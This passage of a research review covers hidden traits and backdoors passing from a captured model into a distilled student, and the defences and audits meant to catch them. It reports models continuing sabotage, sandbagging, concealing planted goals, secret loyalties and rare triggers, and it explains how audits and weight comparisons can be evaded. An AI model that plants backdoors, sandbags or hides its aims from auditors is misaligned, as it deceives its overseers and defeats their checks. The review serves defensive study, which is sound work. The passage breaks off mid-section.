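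Language models can write backdoored training data when told to. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) gave AI agents a topic and a target behaviour, and the agents wrote both triggers that blend into ordinary instructions and responses meant to look like clean data. Today's models are considerably more capable. But those agents had explicit instructions and could write the prompts as well as the answers. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model would plant a backdoor in a student on its own initiative, or whether it could do so using only its answers to someone else's questions.

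The nearest evidence on models' willingness to sabotage comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which placed Claude models in scenarios where they worked as research agents inside an AI company and sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advises caution because its tests cover only some kinds of misaligned behaviour and models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. Continuing sabotage is also easier than devising it and keeping it consistent over thousands of answers.

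We can infer little from these rates about a model whose developer wanted it to sabotage a student. A rival could train its model to plant a particular backdoor whenever it receives the kinds of questions people use for distillation, and the model would not need a plan or motive of its own. But if the holder trains the student only on text, the captured model has to put the planted behaviour into its answers, which the holder can search before training.

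## Limiting what the student inherits

Besides searching the answers before training, a holder can choose a student that isn't related to the captured model, remove unwanted skills from the captured model before it writes the answers, reword the answers, and change how the student trains. After training, the holder can search the student's weights for anything unwanted that it still inherited. Each precaution tends to reduce how much of the wanted skill the student learns.

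### A student with no shared ancestor

Subliminal learning works best between models with the same starting weights, as the theorem would suggest, so the safest student comes from another model family. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million lists of numbers, and a Qwen student and a Llama student both trained on them. Depending on the settings, the Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. But the original Llama model named no cats in 1,000 answers, so a little of the preference did transfer.

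Misalignment may transfer even less between model families. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, had malicious Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers write lists of numbers. They trained each student on the quarter of a teacher's lists that looked most characteristic of the trait, judging by the student's probabilities. A Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's lists gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. When the teacher and student came from different families, the average stayed below 1% in all six pairings. The Llama students are weak evidence of this difference, because they hardly changed even with a Llama teacher.

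Exceptions occur. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched for them in small models, most with 160 million parameters, by training thousands of students under many settings. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students qualified, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% qualified and the median gain among them was 0.8 points, but one student gained 61. When the two had different architectures, 14% qualified, and the largest gain was 19 points.

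The same experiments weaken the case for full fine-tuning as a protection, because Tang and colleagues still found transfer when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer.

Different versions of the same model belong to the same family. Blank and colleagues compared the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 and found that a steering vector from either version helped predict what the other wrote when it had the same trait. This had not worked between families.

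**Testing for a common ancestor.** The holder has the weights of both models, so it can check whether they secretly share an ancestor.

The simplest test of whether two models started from the same weights compares the order of their hidden units. A layer has thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Random initialisation sets the order, and ordinary training preserves it. If unit 500 in one model most resembles unit 500 in the other, and the same holds for most other units, the two models almost certainly started from the same weights.

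Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They pair the units of two models by similarity, then calculate the rank correlation between each unit's position and its partner's. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so they can calculate the exact probability of getting a correlation that high by chance. With four units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the probability for related models was too small for the computer to represent.

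The researchers compared 21 models in all 210 pairs, 69 of which shared an ancestor, and identified every related pair. One model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was derived from its ancestor, so heavy further training doesn't hide the relationship.

Shuffling the hidden units hides the relationship from this version of the test, and a rival could do that in minutes. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that uses a feature of most modern language models: each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them, so anyone who shuffles the units has to move both calculations in the same way. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once by each calculation, and checks whether the matches agree. It works on models with different architectures, and it still found the relationship after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch.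 It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It doesn't give an exact probability, but its scores behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a way to test whether two models are related without running them. The method multiplies the weights that lead into each block of a network by the weights that lead out of it, subtracts the part that all trained networks have in common, and compares what remains. Shuffling or rescaling the units leaves the product unchanged. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. The two models must have the same width and number of layers. Most of the tests used models of 30 million parameters or fewer, but the method also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of Llama 2 and seven non-relatives.

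Other tests can detect different relationships between models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that random initialisation leaves in a model and that remains detectable throughout later training. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These values line up closely for the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, although models of different sizes usually start from different weights. A holder could use this method to check whether two models came from the same developer's production process.

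None of the tests based on starting weights can detect that a model learned from a teacher's outputs if it started from fresh weights. The rival may have distilled its model in this way from the open model that the holder's student descends from, and nobody has established whether such a link would help a trait pass to the student.

Students learn less from teachers that don't resemble them, so an unrelated student ends up less skilled. Starting with sequence distillation, which is less likely to pass on backdoors, recovers some of the lost skill.

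### Cleaning the answers

After choosing a student, the holder can filter the captured model's answers and have a trusted model reword them. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the main test of both measures. Its teacher models had a hidden liking for one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and gave short answers to about 52,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers deleted every answer in which a keyword search or a language model detected the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the teacher that liked the United Kingdom wrote "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

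Students of these teachers often named the target when asked for a favourite, while students of a neutral teacher almost never did. Draganov and colleagues then tried eleven defences on the data. One of them, deleting 10% of the answers at random, is really a control. The table shows how often students named the target after three of the eleven, averaged over GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The informed filter was a language model given a full description of the attack, including the target.

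| Target | Random deletion | Informed filter | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 65% | 56% | 38% |
| Ronald Reagan | 79% | 66% | 42% |
| Stalin | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 44% | 48% |

The researchers describe the reductions as marginal. This is fair for the filter, but rewording lowered the rate by at least two-fifths for three of the four targets and had no effect for the fourth, the United Kingdom. Each student answered only 50 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

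The informed filter flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the answers, roughly what such filters flag in clean data, although it caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. Four methods that look for unusual clusters of examples also failed. A classifier trained on real samples of the poisoned answers stopped the liking for Stalin but left the other three at 34–56%.

One reason may be that a filter judges examples one at a time, while the signal can lie in the data as a whole. Tang and colleagues measured how often each number appeared in a biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In the small Pythia models, the new lists passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the originals, even though no single list was suspicious. In OLMo the share was only 5–36%, and in earlier experiments with chat models, similar changes removed most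 of the effect, so frequencies are at best part of the explanation.

**Why ordinary text crosses between families.** Changing the student's family gave much less protection here than it did with lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues trained three more students on 20,000 answers from a Gemma 3 teacher:

| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
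| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

The rates ranged from 6% to 96%, and the student closest to the teacher in name had the lowest rate. Students of a neutral teacher scored zero in every case.

The likely explanation is that the two kinds of data carry different signals. The link between a number and a cat seems to be mostly an accident of one network's weights, so it doesn't carry over to another network, whereas turns of phrase are linked to a country in human writing, which every language model has learned from. The informed filter removed an answer from the United Kingdom data that listed "bin liners" among party supplies, while the rewording model changed the phrase to "trash bags". Subtler habits of wording and emphasis could survive both measures, and any model trained on enough English might associate them with Britain.

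Draganov and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and they haven't found the features responsible. Two of their results support it: rewording weakened the effect without removing it, and the effect was far stronger with prompts that allow many different answers, such as a request for a story, than with narrower ones. With 5,000 very open prompts, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open prompts. Steering vectors, which explain much of the transfer through numbers, reproduced little of this effect. Students trained on the answers of steered teachers usually named the target, or something close to it, less than 20% of the time, even though the researchers hadn't filtered the teachers' openly enthusiastic answers.

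A holder can apply the finding about prompts by asking for factual answers, calculations and formal proofs, which give the captured model less room to choose its wording than essays or strategic advice do. They are also easier to check.

The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had as strong an effect as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Diluting the data might therefore also help. However, when Prasanna and colleagues mixed a trusted model's own answers into mathematical training data, neither dilution nor rewording was among the measures they judged effective.

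Draganov and colleagues didn't measure how much useful skill the rewording destroys. The loss probably depends on the material. A trusted model can restate a short fact without understanding much, but it has to follow a difficult proof or synthesis to reword it correctly, and the holder wanted the captured model for work that its own models can't follow. Filtering destroys less skill and is still worth doing for the faults it can detect, such as visible weaknesses in programs.

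### Removing a skill from the teacher first

If the holder doesn't want the student to have a particular skill, such as designing pathogens, it can train the captured model to lose that skill before distillation, which researchers call unlearning. The usual unlearning methods mostly hide the skill, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network makes the skill much harder to restore.

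They first trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the unwanted skill, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Korean had evidently remained somewhere in the bilingual model's weights, and the copying had passed none of it on to the fresh network. The researchers found the same pattern when they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

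A holder has no ideal model to copy, so it has to use an ordinary unlearning method on the teacher. In tests of such methods too, the students resisted relearning much better than the suppressed teachers did, and some came close to a model trained only on filtered data. Their resistance depended on the quality of the unlearning. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on wanted problems and 1.3% on unwanted ones, while another left it with 62% and 6.8%. Students of the second teacher relearned the unwanted skill more easily.

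Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student as a damaged copy of the suppressed model. Its weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

where α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. Further distillation then repairs the copy. More damage takes more computation to repair and makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

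The students lost little skill in these toy cases, where the researchers kept repairing most students until they had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills. The loss was larger in a more realistic test, in which the researchers removed hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from a Gemma model with two billion parameters. The repaired model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Lee and colleagues suspect they stopped the repair too early, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

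A holder whose student comes from another model family already has the fresh network, so it needs to add only the unlearning step. Unlearning could work well for a skill the holder can name, but removing a goal it can't name is much harder.

Unlearning needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the holder has none. Even with examples, a goal would be harder to separate from the skills the holder wants to keep than Korean is from English, because a goal shows in how the model uses those skills. For example, if a captured chemistry model favours the rival's materials, that preference appears within otherwise good chemistry. The holder also couldn't repeat the relearning test, which requires knowing what the student might relearn.

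Hiding a trait in the teacher's outputs doesn't reliably stop a related student from inheriting it either, as Prasanna and colleagues showed in their experiment with secret quirks. The damaged copy saves computation by keeping some of the teacher's weights, but this makes it a related student, so it looks like a poor choice when the holder is worried about an unknown goal.

### Changing how the student trains

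The holder can also alter the training itself. Prasanna and colleagues tested several methods with teachers that were strong at mathematics and had a hidden preference for owls, wolves or elephants. Two of the methods preserved the student's gain in mathematics and substantially reduced its preference for the animal.

The first was inoculation prompting, which places an instruction such as "You love owls" before the training examples. Because the instruction already accounts for the bias in the examples, training is less likely to build that bias into the student's ordinary behaviour. The method only works if the holder knows which bias to name in the instruction.

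The second was to make more passes through fewer distinct examples, keeping the total at 16,000. This requires no knowledge of the trait, and it fits Dong and colleagues' finding that traits transfer more strongly with more distinct examples. It may not help when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each used many times, passed on about 90% as much of a preference as 20,000 texts did. Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens didn't help, since a liking for bears passed most strongly when students used the top 5 to 30 tokens at each position.

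**A penalty for drifting.** Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student for moving away from its starting point. The loss becomes

ordinary loss + λ × KL(starting model ‖ student)

where KL is the same divergence that logit distillation uses. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The researchers tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems.

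| Training | Change in probability of naming the animal | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher, no penalty | −0.2 points | 25.2 points |
| Biased teacher, no penalty | +3.3 points | 23.0 points |
| Biased teacher, early penalty | +0.9 points | 22.2 points |

On average, the penalty removed about three-quarters of the preference and reduced the mathematics gain by less than one point, but the results varied by model. Llama gained 27.5 points in mathematics with the penalty and 34.8 without it. Gemma, which had picked up the strongest preferences, kept almost a third of them. Freezing some of the student's layers and rewording the prompts both gave less consistent results.

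The penalty works better when it is applied early. In a further test, the teacher wrote its solutions in French. Without a penalty, the student answered English questions in French 75% of the time, averaged over the course of training. With the early penalty it did so 5.5% of the time, the same as before training. When the researchers applied the penalty only during the last pass, the figure was 39%, and the student also did worse at mathematics. With the early penalty, the student's mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary training, so it lost about a quarter of the gain.

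Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably transfer misalignment to their students, so they couldn't test whether the penalty stops it. School mathematics is also an easy case, because the student could already do some of it. A holder wants skills that its student lacks, and a student with more to learn has to move further from where it started. Other penalties may increase the transfer of unwanted traits, judging by the title of *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The holder would do well to give a teacher a harmless trait and measure how the penalty affects its transfer to the student.

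**Blocking one direction.** If the holder can name the trait it fears, it can leave the student free to move in every other way. Liu and colleagues measure movement towards a trait as

δ = *w* · (ℓ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ lists the log-probabilities the student gives to a fixed set of answers, ℓ₀ is the same list before training, and *w* weights the answers by how well they distinguish a model with the trait from one without it. The penalty is zero while δ stays within a narrow range and grows with the square of its distance outside that range.

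This reduced misaligned answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% and mentions of owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy barely fell in Qwen, and it fell about four points in the animal tests with Llama. A general KL penalty suppressed misalignment equally well but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. However, the task in these tests was writing valid lists of numbers, so they don't measure how much chemistry or mathematics a student would lose.

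A holder could set up corridors for a few broad traits, such as malice or favouring the rival. Liu and colleagues tried two traits at once. They leave open whether the method can handle many, or whether longer training would get around the corridor. Most of the evidence for all these changes to training comes from stated preferences and answers to questions, rather than from traits that affect actions, such as the tendency to hack a chess environment that Dubiński and colleagues passed to a student.

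### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

A holder who can't name the trait might still recognise it by its consistency across students. If a captured model's disposition affects everything it writes, every student should pick up about the same amount of it, whatever the training examples are about. Skills should vary much more, since programs and news summaries teach different things. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) uses this difference in a method called STIFLE.

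The holder has one teacher generate *m* datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same student on each. Let Δⱼ be the change in the weights from dataset *j*, and Δ̄ the average of these changes. The scatter matrix records how the changes vary around their average:

*S* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

The estimated direction of the trait is then

*û* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄ ÷ |*S*⁻¹Δ̄|

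Multiplying by the inverse of *S* shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree and enlarges those in which they agree.

Suppose the changes contain only a trait and a skill, which are at right angles and whose strengths vary independently across the datasets. *S* then has the two variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so applying its inverse divides each average by the corresponding variance.

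| | Average strength | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

The skill accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the average change's squared length. After the division, the trait accounts for more than 99.99%. A holder who removed the average change without dividing first would have destroyed most of what the student had learned.

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions. The trait must appear in every change with the same sign and vary much less, relative to its size, than any shared skill. Its strength must not rise and fall with the strength of any skill. The datasets must also be varied enough that whatever is peculiar to each one cancels out in the average. If ρ is a direction's variance divided by the square of its average, the share of *û*'s squared length that points away from the trait is at most

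(ρ of the trait ÷ lowest ρ of any skill)²

plus a small error. In the example this is (0.01 ÷ 0.36)², or about 0.0008.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including programming, reasoning, news summaries and lists of minerals or musical instruments. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. For each task on which they measured performance, they found a removal strength that eliminated the student's preference for an animal with almost no loss of performance.

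Removing a direction doesn't reveal what it means. To find that out, Egan and colleagues subtracted five to eight times the normal amount, and the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, like one about the capital of France. At higher strengths it produced nonsense. A holder could look for clues in off-topic answers like the one about France without having guessed the trait beforehand.

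The formula always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. That direction might reflect only a tendency to write short sentences, if that is the captured model's most consistent influence. If the model has several consistent traits, the formula will blend them, giving the most weight to the most consistent. The number of datasets also limits how many skills the method can separate from the trait. The proof allows at most *m* − 2 shared skills, which is seven with nine datasets, but a student might learn hundreds from a captured model.

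The method fails if a goal grows in exact proportion to a skill. For example, if the preference for the rival's materials rises in step with the amount of chemistry in a dataset, the two form a single direction in the weights, and no calculation on the weight changes can separate them. Egan and colleagues think this is unlikely for the traits that researchers have transferred so far. They also argue that a trait which appears in only some datasets is less of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. That argument is reasonable for a trait like a favourite animal, but less reassuring for a holder, whose main fear may well be a goal that appears only in one kind of work, or a backdoor, which the researchers didn't test.

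STIFLE also depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. The subliminal learning theorem, which gives the reason to expect a trait in every change, assumes that shared starting point. With an unrelated student, the trait may leave no consistent mark that the formula can isolate, even if the student has picked up some of it from the ordinary wording of the training text. The method is therefore least dependable on an unrelated student, which is the kind the holder should prefer. If the holder can obtain a model with the same base as the captured model, it could train copies of that model only to learn which traits the captured model passes on, and then check the unrelated student for them.

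## Testing the student for inherited goals

An audit is a search for hidden goals or behaviour in a model, by questioning it or examining its internals. Someone who has trained a student on a captured model's outputs is better placed to audit the student than most auditors, because they have its starting weights and all of its training data, and can train extra models for comparison.

### Comparing the student with other models

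Suppose a student that learned chemistry from the captured model uses the rival's materials in 30% of its synthesis routes. That figure means little by itself, so the holder gives three other models the same test. The results might look like this:

| Model | Routes that use the rival's materials |
|---|---|
| Student | 30% |
| Starting model, before distillation | 10% |
| Student with no teacher | 12% |
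| Captured model | 45% |

The starting model's 10% shows that the student didn't simply have the preference all along. But almost any training changes a model, so the increase might have nothing to do with the captured model. The student with no teacher helps test this because it starts from the same weights and trains on the same prompts, but people or a trusted model write the answers. Its rate barely rose, so the prompts and the training process explain little of the increase. The answers it trains on should match the captured model's in length and format, or a difference in style could look like an inherited preference.

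The captured model's 45% rate makes inheritance the most likely explanation. A low rate would not have ruled out inheritance, because the captured model may hide the preference during testing, as the teachers with secret quirks often did. The holder also needs several students of each kind, because the agents that learned to destroy files varied enormously between identical training runs.

These comparisons only work for behaviour the holder has thought to measure. To find anything else, the holder has to question the student widely without knowing what to look for.

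### How often blind audits succeed

In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what the model's makers planted in it, so researchers can measure how often auditors find it. In the best-known one, run in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that aim. Three of four teams found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access to the model's internals helped. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the goal, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

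Anthropic's game had no innocent models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute included some in a later game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes for deception, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three honest models and missed one sandbagger.

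The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training also improved some honest models, and the auditors' final score was two out of five. A distilled student will probably have many harmless habits from its teacher's style, so a holder's auditors could easily make the same mistake.

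False alarms make an audit much less informative. Suppose an audit flags 60% of students that have inherited a goal and 30% of those that haven't. If the holder initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its student has inherited a goal, a flag should raise that estimate to 18% and a pass should lower it to 6%.

Sheshadri and colleagues made auditing repeatable by having an AI agent do it. Their AuditBench consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

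| What the agent could use | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and records of another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and answers whose opening words a second model supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and user messages written by the suspect model | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model generated many varied inputs for the agent. Without these inputs, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. Making a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what it trained on. For example, one suspect model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and when it had to write the user's side, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

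Tools that read activations did worse overall but sometimes helped where chat alone usually failed. In one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

How the suspect model had been trained affected success more than any tool did. Average success was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. On the latter group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A distilled student also learns from demonstrations. The agent always made its ten guesses, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate.

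The best published result on AuditBench comes from training the suspect model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of a Llama model, each with a known behaviour, then trained one small LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies report its behaviour when asked. An agent with this adapter found the planted behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. AuditBench now lists 58.0% for its best tool, so the real improvement may be tiny.

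When Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of the adapter to the AI Security Institute's two sandbaggers, 33.0% of the answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. The difference is useful, but the holder would need comparison models to know what rate to expect from a student that doesn't sandbag. One advantage for the holder is that an adapter works on models fine-tuned from the same base, and the holder chose the student's base.

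Training can also bring out a planted behaviour directly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The result is less impressive because the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour clearly and often when prompted.

### Covertly biased students and passwords

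Draganov and colleagues audited students much like the ones a holder would produce. Some had acquired a bias toward Ronald Reagan from harmless-looking answers. Others had acquired a bias toward Catholicism that appeared only when a prompt alluded to Reagan. The researchers asked questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and, where they could, supplied the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to". A language model then judged whether the responses showed anything unusual.

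| Model | Always biased, questioned | Always biased, prefilled answer | Password, questioned | Password, prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Using direct questions, the judge detected every student that was always biased but usually couldn't identify the bias. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1 and in none for GPT-4.1 mini or OLMo. It also often flagged the clean model by mistake, and its rate of doing so under direct questioning differed between the two rounds, so small gaps in the table mean little.

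The audits did worse on the students with a password because none of the questions contained it. Without an allusion to Reagan, most of these students had no unusual preference to detect, and prefilling an answer doesn't change that. Even for Gemma, which the judge flagged 80% of the time, no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

Petri is a program that uses one language model to question the suspect model over many turns and another to score the conversation. It could barely distinguish any of these students from the clean model. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needed, the always-biased students scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4.

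Knowing the circumstances isn't always enough either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested Qwen models trained to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when the user already holds views that would benefit that politician. They did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Auditors using five questioning techniques never found the loyalty when they didn't know which politician the models favoured, even if they knew the condition. Once they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. When the researchers told Petri both the politician and the condition, it got loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of conversations, but from the same model without the training in 70%. An auditor who pushes hard enough for one answer may therefore get it from a model that doesn't have the loyalty.

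**The arithmetic of rare triggers.** If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that at least one of *n* random tests contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one in a million inputs contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The holder would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it, or about six million if the auditors recognised the bad behaviour only half the time they saw it. A student that answers a million questions a day would receive the trigger about once a day.

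Passing all 10,000 tests rules out common triggers. If a trigger appeared in more than three of every 10,000 inputs, the tests had at least a 95% chance of catching it, assuming the auditors recognised the behaviour. But a rarer trigger could still go undetected and affect nearly 300 answers in every million.

A good clue makes tests much more likely to include the trigger. Suppose the holder learns that the trigger involves a class of catalysts that comes up in one of every 1,000 questions. Within that class, the trigger appears once in 1,000 questions, so 10,000 tests drawn from the class would almost certainly include it. The best place to look for such a clue is inside the student.

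### Looking for what training changed

Examining a whole network is hard, so auditors often examine only the difference between a model before and after training, which researchers call model diffing. The simplest version compares activations. For each of the first few positions in a text, the auditor calculates

*δ* = average activations of the student − average activations of the starting model

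over thousands of ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, one of which had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. When the researchers added a multiple of *δ* to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee. An AI agent that saw such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

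Another approach compares the weights, as Zhong and Raghunathan did. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the directions in which a model changed most into lists of words, using an estimate of how the network's later layers transform each direction. They planted backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion parameters. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string. They also trained a version that was penalized for giving whale words noticeable probability when the string was absent. The table shows how high the first whale-related word ranked in a list of 72,558.

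| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1st | 1st |
| Activations on ordinary text | 131st | 13,983rd |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1st | 8,582nd |

Comparing weights can also fail, because an attacker can hide the change by shuffling the network's hidden units or by training only the parts that read from its main stream of activations. All of these evasions require control over the student's training. The holder keeps that control, so it can use all three kinds of comparison.

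The controls in this study also show how easily a comparison can mislead. The researchers trained each control on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high when the researchers examined its weights. With LoRA training, these words ranked just as high in the control, so they were evidence only that training had affected refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same problem with a method for finding triggers, which ranked some triggers first or second in the whole vocabulary but ranked them as highly in controls without a backdoor. A holder could still use such a ranking to choose which words to test.

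**Activations are harder to interpret after broad training.** A student that has learned chemistry from a million worked solutions differs from its starting model in many ways, most of them wanted. The traces in activations come from narrow training, where all the examples have something in common, and mixing in ordinary text removed most of these traces. A holder might do better by comparing the student with the one that had no teacher. Both learned from the same prompts, so some of the ordinary changes should cancel out.

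Sparse autoencoders can break the remaining difference into features, but the holder then has to work out where each feature came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that takes an autoencoder trained on the base model and trains it further in three stages. The first stage uses the base model's activations on the new training data, the second uses the fine-tuned model's activations on the old data, and the third uses the fine-tuned model's activations on the new data. A feature that appears only in the third stage probably came from the fine-tuning. This precaution is worthwhile because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, an apparent difference between two models can come partly from how the autoencoder was trained.

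In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) exaggerate a hidden bias to make it easier to find. They distilled a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta into a Llama student and stopped training while the preference still showed only on the relevant subject. They then trained a small attachment, called a cartridge, to make the starting model imitate that student on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The cartridge has about four million adjustable numbers, compared with the model's three billion, so it can't copy every difference between the student and the starting model and mostly copies the most consistent one.

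With the cartridge attached, Petri found the owl preference in 70% of its sessions, up from 37% for the student itself, and the Fanta preference in 100%, up from 33%. Larger attachments had enough capacity to copy the student's restraint as well as its bias, and with LoRA, Petri found the owl preference in only 10% of sessions.

These are good results for an auditor that didn't know the subject, although the researchers told Petri to look for preferences. The case was also favourable, because the teacher's preference came from an instruction at the start of its input, and the cartridge acts on the model in much the same place. A preference that training has built into a captured model's weights might be harder to detect.

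### Putting an inherited trait into words

The holder can also look for a trait in the training data before the student learns from it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for the written instruction that best explains a set of outputs.

Suppose a teacher is the starting model with a hidden instruction such as "You love cats", and it writes lists of numbers. If the auditor gives the starting model some other instruction *s* and measures how well it predicts those lists, then on average

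loss with *s* = constant + KL(model with the hidden instruction ‖ model with *s*)

The KL term is zero for the original instruction, so in theory no other instruction explains the data better. Trying every possible instruction is hopeless, so SALVE proceeds in stages:

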